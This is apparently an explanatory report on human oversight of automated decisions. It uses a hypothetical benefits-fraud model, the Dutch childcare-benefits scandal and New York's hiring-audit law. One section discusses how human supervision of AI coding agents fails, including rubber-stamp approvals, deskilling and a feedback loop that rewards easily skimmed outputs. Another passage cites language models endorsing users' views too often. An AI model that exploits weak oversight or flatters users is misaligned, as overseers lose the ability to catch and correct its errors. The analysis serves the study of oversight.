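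Participants in the experiment also had little independent evidence with which to challenge a recommendation, because they knew only six facts about each applicant, such as age and income. A caseworker who can open the file or telephone the claimant has more to go on. But follow-up interviews with 13 participants showed another obstacle to correction that would also arise in a real office. When their own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

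*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people, AI and the two together across a much wider range of tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

Combinations of people and AI tended to succeed when the people alone were better than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who are better at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI.

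In a later trial with a similar result, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage disappeared when doctors used it.

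These findings are awkward for human oversight, because organisations often adopt AI precisely where they expect it to outperform their staff. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that the same people whose imperfections a system is meant to overcome end up supervising it. However, improving average accuracy is not the only reason to have an overseer. An overseer who slightly worsened the average but prevented a few disastrous mistakes would look like a failure if researchers compared only average scores. To judge an overseer properly, they would have to weight each mistake by the harm it causes.

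### Explanations, delays and training

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant improvement from explanations across the experiments they pooled, although many developers hope that people will supervise a system better if it explains its outputs. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. An explanation can make a recommendation sound more convincing without giving the reader any way to check it.

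Making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce overreliance on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people replaced ingredients in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it, or make their own choice first. These obstacles reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with explanations alone, but did not eliminate it. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that judges its product by customer satisfaction might remove the most useful safeguard.

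The benefits office could have caseworkers record their own judgement before they see the risk score. But they would still know that the model had flagged every file they review, which suggests that something is wrong with each one. The office could mix in some unflagged applications to make the caseworkers' judgements more independent, which would also help it find fraud the model had missed.

Training seems to work best when people experience the machine's failures instead of just hearing about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the adviser's recommendations more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the study had so few participants. Sterz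 and colleagues describe the general evidence on training as inconsistent.

An organisation can also give people fewer cases to review. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system proceeds by itself, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, restricting people's choices in this way made their decisions more accurate.

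This lets the overseer concentrate on uncertain cases, but nobody checks for mistakes the model makes with high confidence. The 95% is also an average, so a model could meet it overall and do much worse for a small group, such as people without a permanent address. The office would still need to review a random sample of the confident cases.

### Green's objection and the replies

If reviewers often fail, requiring human review could do harm by making a bad system look safe. Green (2022) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which reviews 41 policies. According to Crick's (2026) summary in *Human rights in the loop*, the policies often assume that people can do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. Green adds that such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla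 and Radeljić).

The benefits office could easily do this. Suppose journalists discover that 70% of the fraud model's flags are wrong, and the city replies that a caseworker reviews every one. If the caseworker is inattentive, 665 of the 700 wrongly flagged people still face a needless investigation, but the city's answer sounds reassuring and the model stays in use.

Green would shift the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a public body would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the body could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

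One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about overseers. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators found errors in automated systems, and to growing knowledge of what helps operators do this. The Parliament Magazine's article adds that child welfare workers have corrected wrong advice and that people have taken over from self-driving cars in time to avoid danger. These examples show that oversight can work, but Green objects to rules that assume it will. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, concludes much as Green does that organisations should rely on human monitors only in cases where they have proven effective.

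Crootof and colleagues argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which Crick also summarises, that organisations put people into automated processes for several reasons besides correcting errors. A person can slow a process down, justify a decision to those it affects, or be someone they can talk to. A caseworker who catches few mistakes may still help a confused claimant understand a letter. This is a good reason to keep the caseworker, but the office should then not present them as a safeguard against wrong flags.

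Defenders of oversight rules can also argue that a weak reviewer is better than none, since even the inattentive one spares 35 people an investigation. This is true if the city would have used the model anyway. If the city council approved the model because human review was promised, the rule may have exposed 665 people to needless investigations. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens, so it is unclear how strong Green's claim about legitimacy is. His demand for evidence before adoption is easier to accept, and the office could meet it by running a trial with planted files.

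### Supervising AI agents

The fraud model produces one output for each application. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, some of which depend on earlier ones, and its user often has to supervise it while doing other work. Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests. As with the caseworker, a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. The trial with paid testers is stronger evidence of a problem, because human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands.

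Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

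These users seem to be moving from being in the loop to being on the loop, which may be a sensible use of their attention. But the figures do not measure whether they interrupted at the right moments, and people who used the agent 750 times may always have differed from those who gave up early. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as a person interrupted it. That is useful when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it does not protect against mistakes the agent fails to detect.

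Mitchell and colleagues think the way companies design agents makes these problems worse. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, reasoning, tool use and results, often faster than anyone can read, and judge whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

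Skills can also decline when people seldom use them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a more capable machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moments when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies of lost skills, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance, as well as brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model.

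Little of this evidence comes from people who supervised agents over a long period. Some of the best evidence on lost skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate in examinations done without AI fell to 22.4%. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The result is still worrying because the doctors were experienced specialists doing a familiar task.

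Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a confident summary without checking it. The developer treats the approval as success and trains the next version to produce more summaries of that kind. Those summaries are easier to skim, so users check even less. The same could happen in the benefits office if the developer retrained the fraud model on the inattentive reviewer's decisions. Of the 950 flags that the reviewer upheld, 665 were wrong, and the model would learn to repeat those mistakes. The office could prevent this by training only on the results of completed investigations. For agents, nobody has yet shown the full loop in practice, though each step is plausible.

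Their remedies include some that resemble the trials above, such as asking users to commit to a view before they see the agent's. Others change the working day:

- People regularly do the task without AI, to keep their skills.
- Overseers take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Nobody approves work from which they personally benefit.
- Managers plant known errors and give overseers a rest or retraining if they miss them.
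- Automated checks deal with anything that does not need judgement.

Unlike warnings, breaks and rotation still work when the overseer is too tired to notice a loss of concentration. Monitoring is more problematic. Recording how long people spend on each approval could help managers detect fatigue, but it is also workplace surveillance. If managers used the records to judge performance, people could leave each request open longer before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties.

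They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine user reads a result and decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan as it unfolds. This difference is real, but it does not rule out adaptation, and the rise in interruptions among experienced users may be an early example. Another objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that developers rely partly on human approval to align models, so careless approval would weaken the alignment too. That argument is somewhat weaker when developers use less human feedback in training, though Mitchell and colleagues see this as removing a human check rather than solving the problem.

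### Independence and the people around the overseer

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make human involvement meaningful. According to Crick, the committee's test is whether the person reviewing an automated decision is informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

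Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. This addition is important because the committee's test mainly concerns knowledge and independence. The caseworker might correctly conclude that a flag is wrong but be unable to clear it without a manager's signature.

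The test is hard to pass. Many participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would probably have said they made up their own minds, yet the generic program changed which applicants they chose. An office could apply the test by giving the same files to two groups of caseworkers and showing the risk score to only one. If caseworkers who saw a high score upheld many more wrong flags than those who saw no score, their judgement would not be independent in the committee's sense.

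The committee's recommendations do not bind the government. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline for its response.

People who supervise a system can judge its output independently and still consult others. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the people who use a system, those who develop it and those it affects. Professionals develop much of their expertise by consulting colleagues and dealing with disagreement. A risk score that appears certain may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague for advice, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user is a poor substitute for that colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed their users' judgements 49% more often than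 people did.

A caseworker who clears a wrong flag corrects only one case, but if caseworkers tell the developer that the model keeps flagging people who have just changed jobs, the developer can fix the cause. Claimants can add information that neither group has, such as the reason for a sudden change in income. Crick argues that people need to know that AI influenced a decision about them, understand why the decision went against them and have somewhere to challenge it.

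Banks offers a theory and does not test whether better relationships reduce errors. A rule based on it would also be hard to enforce, since an inspector can more easily check whether an overseer has a stop button than whether the overseer trusts the developer. But part of the idea is practical. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the program's advice had been right. The benefits office could hold a monthly meeting where investigators tell caseworkers how the flags they upheld turned out. Without that information, the inattentive reviewer could not know that 665 of the 950 flags were wrong.

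## Correcting, withdrawing and answering for a system

If many of the fraud model's wrong flags have the same cause, someone has to reopen an earlier decision, such as which past cases the model was trained on. Before release, the benefits office can decide which signs of trouble to look for and which decision to reopen if it finds each one.

| What the office monitors | Sign of trouble | Decision to reopen |
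|---|---|---|
| Results of completed investigations | Fewer than three in ten flags are frauds | Release |
| Random checks of unflagged applications | The model keeps missing one kind of fraud | Training data and prediction target |
| Flags on honest claimants in each district | One district's rate is far above the others | Cut-off and measure of fairness |
| Appeals | Claimants win more than one in five | Labels, and the time caseworkers have for each file |
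| Requests for the risk scores | Another department wants to use them | Purpose |

The office also has to decide who may suspend the model. It makes sense to let several people pause it, including the caseworkers' supervisor, but only the head of benefits restart it. A mistaken pause does fairly little harm. The office can check 1,000 applications a year, and would find 300 frauds with the model or 50 by choosing at random. A month of random checks would therefore miss about 21 more frauds than the model would, costing the city $21,000, and trouble about 21 more honest claimants. That harm is real, but probably smaller than the harm of letting the model single out one district for another year.

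Permanent withdrawal becomes harder as the office grows more dependent on the model. After three years, the staff who used to choose files by hand may have left, and the city may have included the savings in its budget. The office can keep a fallback ready by choosing files without the model for one week each year. When it withdraws the model, it has to find any scores that other departments copied, reopen cases that may have gone wrong and keep the records that investigators need.

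### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare costs. The benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration pays them in advance and later reclaims any money it thinks they should not have received. For years, the department wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Some lost their jobs, marriages and homes, according to Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021).

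Some of the most damaging decisions came before anyone built a model. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes how government advisers recommended adding a hardship clause to the law in 2004 to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected the clause, in effect because it wanted the department to work like a machine, and parliament passed the law without it.

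In 2009 the department asked the government's lawyer whether it could cancel a parent's whole allowance if the parent had not paid their own share of the childcare costs. The lawyer argued for judging each case individually and thought a partial allowance was possible, but called the strict approach "arguable". The department chose the strict approach and later extended it to administrative errors. A parent could lose a full year's allowance over a missing signature, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this.

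The risk-classification model followed in 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim other benefits. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains how it worked. Staff trained the model on applications they had already judged correct or incorrect. Every month the model gave new and changed applications for childcare and rent allowances a score from 0 to 1, and the department sent the highest-scoring ones to staff to check.

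One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because they had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. A deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013. After hearing the department's explanation, the deputy concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice, and the department kept the indicator.

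A person made every decision about an allowance, but the staff who handled flagged cases knew neither the score nor the reason for the flag. Hiding the score may have made their judgement more independent, but it also prevented them from noticing that nationality had raised someone's score and telling the model's developers. The staff checked the application against the law and, if something looked wrong, asked for documents. New applicants sometimes waited months for their first payment.

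Parents could lose the allowance if they did not send the documents or if the department failed to record them properly. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the department examined a sample of old files under the supervision of two professors. In 221 of the childcare cases the model had selected, parents had not fully answered a request for information. The department had sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases.

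The model selected almost 93,000 applications, and staff reduced or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of them. The rules were so strict that this figure does not show how many applicants had claimed money they did not deserve, although it would have made the model look accurate by the department's own measure. The department also used the results of these checks to retrain the model.

The model was only one part of the scandal. From 2013 a special anti-fraud team investigated childcare organisations, and the department stopped payments to whole groups of their customers before checking each parent. Officials assumed, without supporting figures, that 80% of these parents were in the wrong. The department also accused between 25,000 and 35,000 people of malice or gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan. A later random check found that 94% of these accusations were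 unjustified by current standards. For twelve days in February 2016, staff automatically made this accusation against anyone with a large enough debt, only to reduce a backlog. Government auditors later found that 990 people were accused in that period, according to the Belastingdienst, the tax administration.

The department's study found no sign that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. That is a low standard, since the other checks were harsh too. The comparison group for rent allowance also turned out to be unsuitable, and the study did not examine whether the model selected the right people. The model's highest scores for childcare went disproportionately to people with low incomes, no partner and no Dutch nationality. The model therefore helps to explain which families faced a check, and because the rules were harsh, a small mistake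 could then ruin them.

### Ten years of warnings

The government's lawyer described a milder approach in 2009, but the department did not adopt one until December 2019. In August 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry, which set childcare policy, called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents who did not know the rules. In late 2014, tax officials proposed reclaiming only the share that parents had failed to pay. Officials at social affairs did not favour a change, and neither minister pursued it.

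In March 2017 a technical coordinator in the benefits department wrote a memo admitting mistakes in one group investigation and recommending compensation. The department's managers did not follow the advice, and the responsible minister never heard about it. The National Ombudsman made a similar recommendation that August. A month later the government told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. The minister who gave that answer later called it idiotic. Most parents in the group did not receive compensation until December 2019, 28 months after the Ombudsman's report.

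The model's history shows how a department can change or stop a system without anyone acknowledging the harm it does. The department removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped predict errors. It stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It withdrew the model permanently in July 2020 because nobody had adequately described the privacy risks in an impact assessment. Managers approved that assessment in March 2021, eight months after the withdrawal.

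Politicians and institutions eventually answered for the scandal. One minister resigned in 2019, the Associated Press reported, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. But Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the next election. The data-protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. A second parliamentary inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people.

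Many parents were still waiting for effective compensation when that report appeared, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). One couple were still trying to get their children back from foster care. As late as May 2026, a state advisory body urged the government to stop large-scale data-driven profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

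### Tracing a harm to a decision

Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, define responsible AI as AI whose developers and users can trace and account for actions throughout its life cycle. They want organisations to assign responsibility for each activity, keep logs and records of key decisions at every stage, and update one risk assessment from planning to deployment, which would show when a risk first became known. Their definition deliberately leaves out ethics, so an organisation could meet it by documenting a bad decision. Without documents, though, an investigator may not be able to find out who made the decision.

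The Dutch investigations repeatedly ran into this problem. Some of the gaps below come from the data-protection authority's report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

| Missing record | What investigators could not establish | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the strict approach in 2009 | Which officials should answer for it | House of Representatives |
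| How staff trained the model before March 2016 | Whether it had used nationality since 2013, as the tax administration said | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens |
| Results of searches that counted applications by nationality | How often staff ran them and what they did with the results | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens |
| What happened to a note about involving politicians in the group-based approach | Why it vanished from the officials' list of actions | House of Representatives |

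An employee had deleted the search results, citing privacy law. Organisations must delete personal data they no longer need, but this can destroy evidence of how they misused it. The tax administration found a better solution in 2019. When it removed second nationalities from its working systems, it kept a copy in a secure archive for investigators.

A complete set of records can change who appears to be at fault. Suppose the benefits office's model flags an honest claimant who has just moved to the city, and her payment arrives two months late. The log shows that a caseworker upheld the flag after 40 seconds. An investigator with only the log would probably blame the caseworker. But the test report shows that the model often wrongly flagged newcomers, and the release note shows that the head of benefits approved it on condition that a specialist would review newcomers' files. The staffing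 records show that nobody appointed the specialist. The caseworker may still have been careless, but the head of benefits was responsible for the main failure.

### The moral crumple zone

The caseworker is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

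After the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged the test driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. American accident investigators found that the driver was looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. The person nearest to an accident can therefore be partly at fault and still take too much of the blame. A fair investigation would cover what that person could see, how long they had to act, and whether the organisation had given them a task that people can reliably do.

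In the Dutch case, the blame fell mostly on the parents. The law made them responsible for the accuracy of complicated applications, and officials treated their mistakes as fraud. This extends Elish's idea from people who operate a system to parents, who had even less control. The 2020 inquiry neither blamed nor cleared the staff who handled their cases, because parliament had excluded lower-ranking officials from its remit.

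### Can early decision-makers answer for later harm?

Conn and Bode propose holding early decision-makers answerable, which would move some of this blame back to the people with the most control. The Dutch case is a good test of whether their proposal could work.

People can often be held responsible for their part in a harm even when many others contributed to it. In the Dutch case, the cabinet could have included a hardship clause, the department could have chosen partial repayment, and the courts could have required proportionate penalties. Any one of these decisions would have prevented much of the harm, so the people behind each choice can answer for it without waiting for the others to accept their share. It is harder to hold someone responsible for a contribution that did harm only in combination with others, such as adding one indicator among dozens, so someone has to be responsible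 for the combination. The inquiry found that two ministries had divided the work so thoroughly that nobody took charge of the overall result.

Turnover among ministers also caused trouble. Three successive junior ministers were responsible for the tax administration between 2013 and 2019, and earlier warnings were lost at each handover. The inquiry could make former ministers testify under oath, but one could not remember whether officials had told him about the risk to innocent parents. A written handover would help. When the benefits office changes heads, the outgoing head could list every unresolved warning about the fraud model, and the incoming head could sign the list. The outgoing head would then answer for any warning missing from the list, and the incoming head for any that stayed unresolved.

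Early decision-makers can fairly be blamed only for harms that someone could have foreseen, and much of the Dutch harm was foreseeable. Advisers had warned about hardship in 2004, and in 2013 a minister told parliament that stricter checks could affect law-abiding people. A less obvious problem emerged in 2022, when an analysis found that another indicator, called "age-BSN" after the Dutch citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The designers may not have expected this, but they could have had someone compare the people the model selected with applicants as a whole. The finance ministry admits that the department regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and financial returns but paid too little attention to its overall results.

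Even a careful organisation will sometimes cause harm that no reasonable check would have caught. In those cases nobody deserves blame, but the person harmed still needs help. The benefits office could promise to compensate anyone whose payment it wrongly delayed, without first deciding who was at fault.

### Complaint and appeal

Internal reviewers work from the organisation's files and usually apply its rules. Claimants know things that are not in the files, have a strong reason to pursue a mistake and can also challenge the rules. For example, a caseworker might correctly conclude that a signature was missing from a parent's claim, but the parent could argue before a judge that this should not cost them a year's allowance.

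The 93,000 applications selected by the Dutch model led to only 3,700 objections, or about 4%, and 334 appeals. These low numbers are weak evidence that most decisions were right, because the decisions were hard to challenge. Amnesty International's *Xenofobe machines* (2021) reports that the tax administration refused to tell parents which information it considered false or which documents were missing. Parents and journalists also could not get meaningful information about the model. The department handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the staff who had made the original decisions. Until October 2019, parents who went to court usually lost, because the judges did not ask whether the penalty was proportionate.

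A right to complain gives people little control unless they know what to challenge and someone independent can change the result. The benefits office could tell each claimant that a model selected their application, explain what the investigator is looking for and send any appeal to a person who did not work on the case. It could also keep paying the claimant until the appeal ends. Dutch parents often had no such protection. In the summer of 2019, the responsible minister let forced debt collection continue in some of the disputed group cases, and he suspended it in November only because parliament insisted.

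People with little money, time or confidence are less likely to appeal, so the office would still need to check some decisions that nobody had challenged. But even a few appeals can reveal a pattern. The fraud model wrongly flags 700 people each year. If 4% of them appealed, the office would receive 28 appeals. If newcomers to the city made up a tenth of the 700, the office would expect about three appeals from them. If it received 12, it would have good reason to check how the model treats newcomers.

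## Whether the frameworks change what organisations do

An organisation can follow a framework faithfully and still build the same systems it would have built without one. To find out whether a framework makes a difference, researchers need to establish whether people can understand it and apply it correctly, whether they use it on real projects, whether it changes their decisions, and whether those changes reduce harm.

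Suppose the benefits office adopts a checklist of 40 questions for AI projects. Staff find it clear and complete it every time, but they file the answers and each project goes ahead as planned, so the checklist has changed nothing. Now suppose that, because of one answer, the head of benefits postpones the fraud model until investigators have checked a random sample of applications. The checklist has now changed a decision, but it has helped claimants only if the model wrongly flags fewer of them than it would have without the delay.

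Most research covers usability and use, which are much cheaper to study than decisions and harm.

### Whether people can use the tools

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, collected 226 tools for responsible AI, including questionnaires, document templates and software that tests for bias. Only 82 (36%) came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a worked example about an imaginary system counted as a check. The researchers looked only at each tool's own documentation, so they would have missed later tests by other people.

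They also recorded which stages of the life cycle each tool addressed. Many tools addressed more than one.

| Stage | Share of the 82 checked tools |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI is worth using | 17% |
| Turning the problem into a technical task | 33% |
| Data collection | 50% |
| Data processing | 54% |
| Statistical modelling | 60% |
| Testing that the system works | 48% |
| Validating it against the criteria for release | 51% |
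| Deployment | 23% |
| Monitoring | 27% |

The intended users included developers for 78% of the checked tools, organisations' leaders for 18%, and the communities a system affects for 10%. The head of benefits would therefore find plenty of help for the developer but little for deciding whether to build a fraud model. Only three checked tools covered both that decision and monitoring. Two of these, a framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft, covered every stage. These figures don't measure how much people use each tool, and one popular checklist may matter more than dozens of obscure ones.

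An evaluation can also show that a tool is easy to use without showing that it works. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, distinguish a tool's usability (how easily people can apply it) from its effectiveness (how far using it causes the desired result). They read 37 publications about 27 tools, which they chose for variety. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and only four publications directly discussed effectiveness.

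In a typical evaluation, one person tried a tool alone, often on a well-known public dataset such as records from the 1994 US census. Real developers work in teams and need a manager's support to act on what they find. One study avoided this problem by telling participants that they made the decisions for their team. That is a reasonable way to test whether people understand a tool's output, but not whether a junior developer could use it to delay a release.

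Usability and effectiveness can conflict. Toolmakers try to fit their products into busy teams' existing routines, sometimes with almost no coding required. But many of these tools exist because those routines produce unfair systems. A tool that prompts a team to stop and talk to claimants will probably get worse reviews than one that produces a fairness score in ten seconds.

Developers can also misuse tools that are easy to use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which developers tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, although other data can still indicate it. In another study, developers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to defend their model. Fairness measures often give conflicting results, as they did in Amsterdam, so someone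 who runs them all has a good chance of finding one that makes the model look fair.

### IEEE 7000 and value-based engineering

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association, sets out a whole design process instead of a single tool. A team studies where people will use a system, asks those it could affect which values are at stake, ranks the values and turns them into requirements. The team then traces each requirement to a feature of the design. Value-based engineering, developed by the Vienna researcher Sarah Spiekermann, follows the same process. Teams identify values through questions based on three moral theories, which cover a product's consequences, its effects on people's character and the duties it might breach.

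Spiekermann and her colleague Kathrin Bednar tested this step with students, who planned products both in the conventional way and with the three theories. The students identified more social and personal values with the theories than with conventional planning, where they concentrated on technical and commercial ones. This is useful evidence that the questions widen what people consider, which matters because in the Hunt–Vitell model people can weigh only the issues they have noticed. But the students had no customer or deadline, and Spiekermann helped lead the group that wrote IEEE 7000. Comparisons of finished systems built with and without the standard are hard to find, so the standard's effect on decisions and harm remains unknown.

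### Whether organisations use them

Companies use these tools and frameworks more than they did a few years ago. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of people who develop AI in industry. In studies from before 2022, many participants first heard of fairness toolkits from the researchers. In studies since 2023, many were already using them at work. Companies have also created specialist jobs, internal audits and committees, and some developers' performance targets now include good documentation.

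Most of this evidence compares different groups of people at different times, and those who agree to an interview about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do. One researcher avoided part of this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They too thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. The review covers studies published up to August 2025, so it largely predates the recent growth in development work by AI agents.

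Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two included controlled experiments. Interviews are a good way to learn how people use a checklist and what gets in their way, but they can't establish what the same team would have done without the checklist.

Researchers can see more of what an organisation actually does by watching it at work. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months, from the publication of its AI principles in November 2020 to an outside audit in late 2021. They sat in on weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people. Besides publishing the principles, the company had written a compliance document and a guide for developers, set up a board to review high-risk uses and started an internal advice service.

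AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its AI principles and another year to spread them through the business. Even during the audit, parts of the company did not know about the compliance document. Staff also disagreed about what the principles covered. One manager said their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical techniques. The company responded by listing examples of what was and wasn't covered. Routine statistical tests were excluded, but an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial was included.

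The auditors examined the company's procedures and some selected projects closely, but they did not test any individual AI system. Because AstraZeneca had no complete list of its systems, the auditors relied on the business units to choose the projects. A unit could have offered a careful project and left out a careless one. An auditor using the same approach at the benefits office might confirm that staff had completed every form but never discover that the fraud model wrongly flagged newcomers.

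The case is good evidence of how slowly a framework spreads through a company of 76,000 people, but much weaker evidence that the framework changed decisions. One employee said working with the ethics team "pushed me to think about my project in different ways", but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the project turned out differently as a result. Mökander and Floridi list measuring outcomes among the main difficulties of ethics-based audits.

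### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be. Publishing the results is meant to make employers want fairer tools, because applicants could avoid employers with poor results.

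For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers had found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit report.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have told applicants by email or put the report where the students could not find it. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. Two companies could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 firms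 that answered the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers could count the employers that complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers had to comply. The sample also consisted mainly of employers that had hired graduates of one university.

One firm reported that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. This might have protected applicants from a biased program or exposed them to a more biased recruiter. Nobody could tell which from the published audits, because the law does not require employers to measure the bias of human recruiters.

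The published audits are weak evidence that hiring became fairer, because employers seem to have been more likely to publish good results. The audits usually included impact ratios, which divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common warning level in American discrimination cases. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below this level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer had removed a report with two low ratios before the students began.

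Poor enforcement also limits what anyone can conclude from New York about audit laws in general. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for the law reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the state auditors phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations. Better enforcement might change more decisions, but inspectors would still need a way to find employers that wrongly think they are exempt.

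Public bodies can have the same difficulty with their own systems. City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. An agency that doesn't regard its fraud model as AI could leave it off the list, and nobody would ask for an assessment.

### Checklists and the appearance of control

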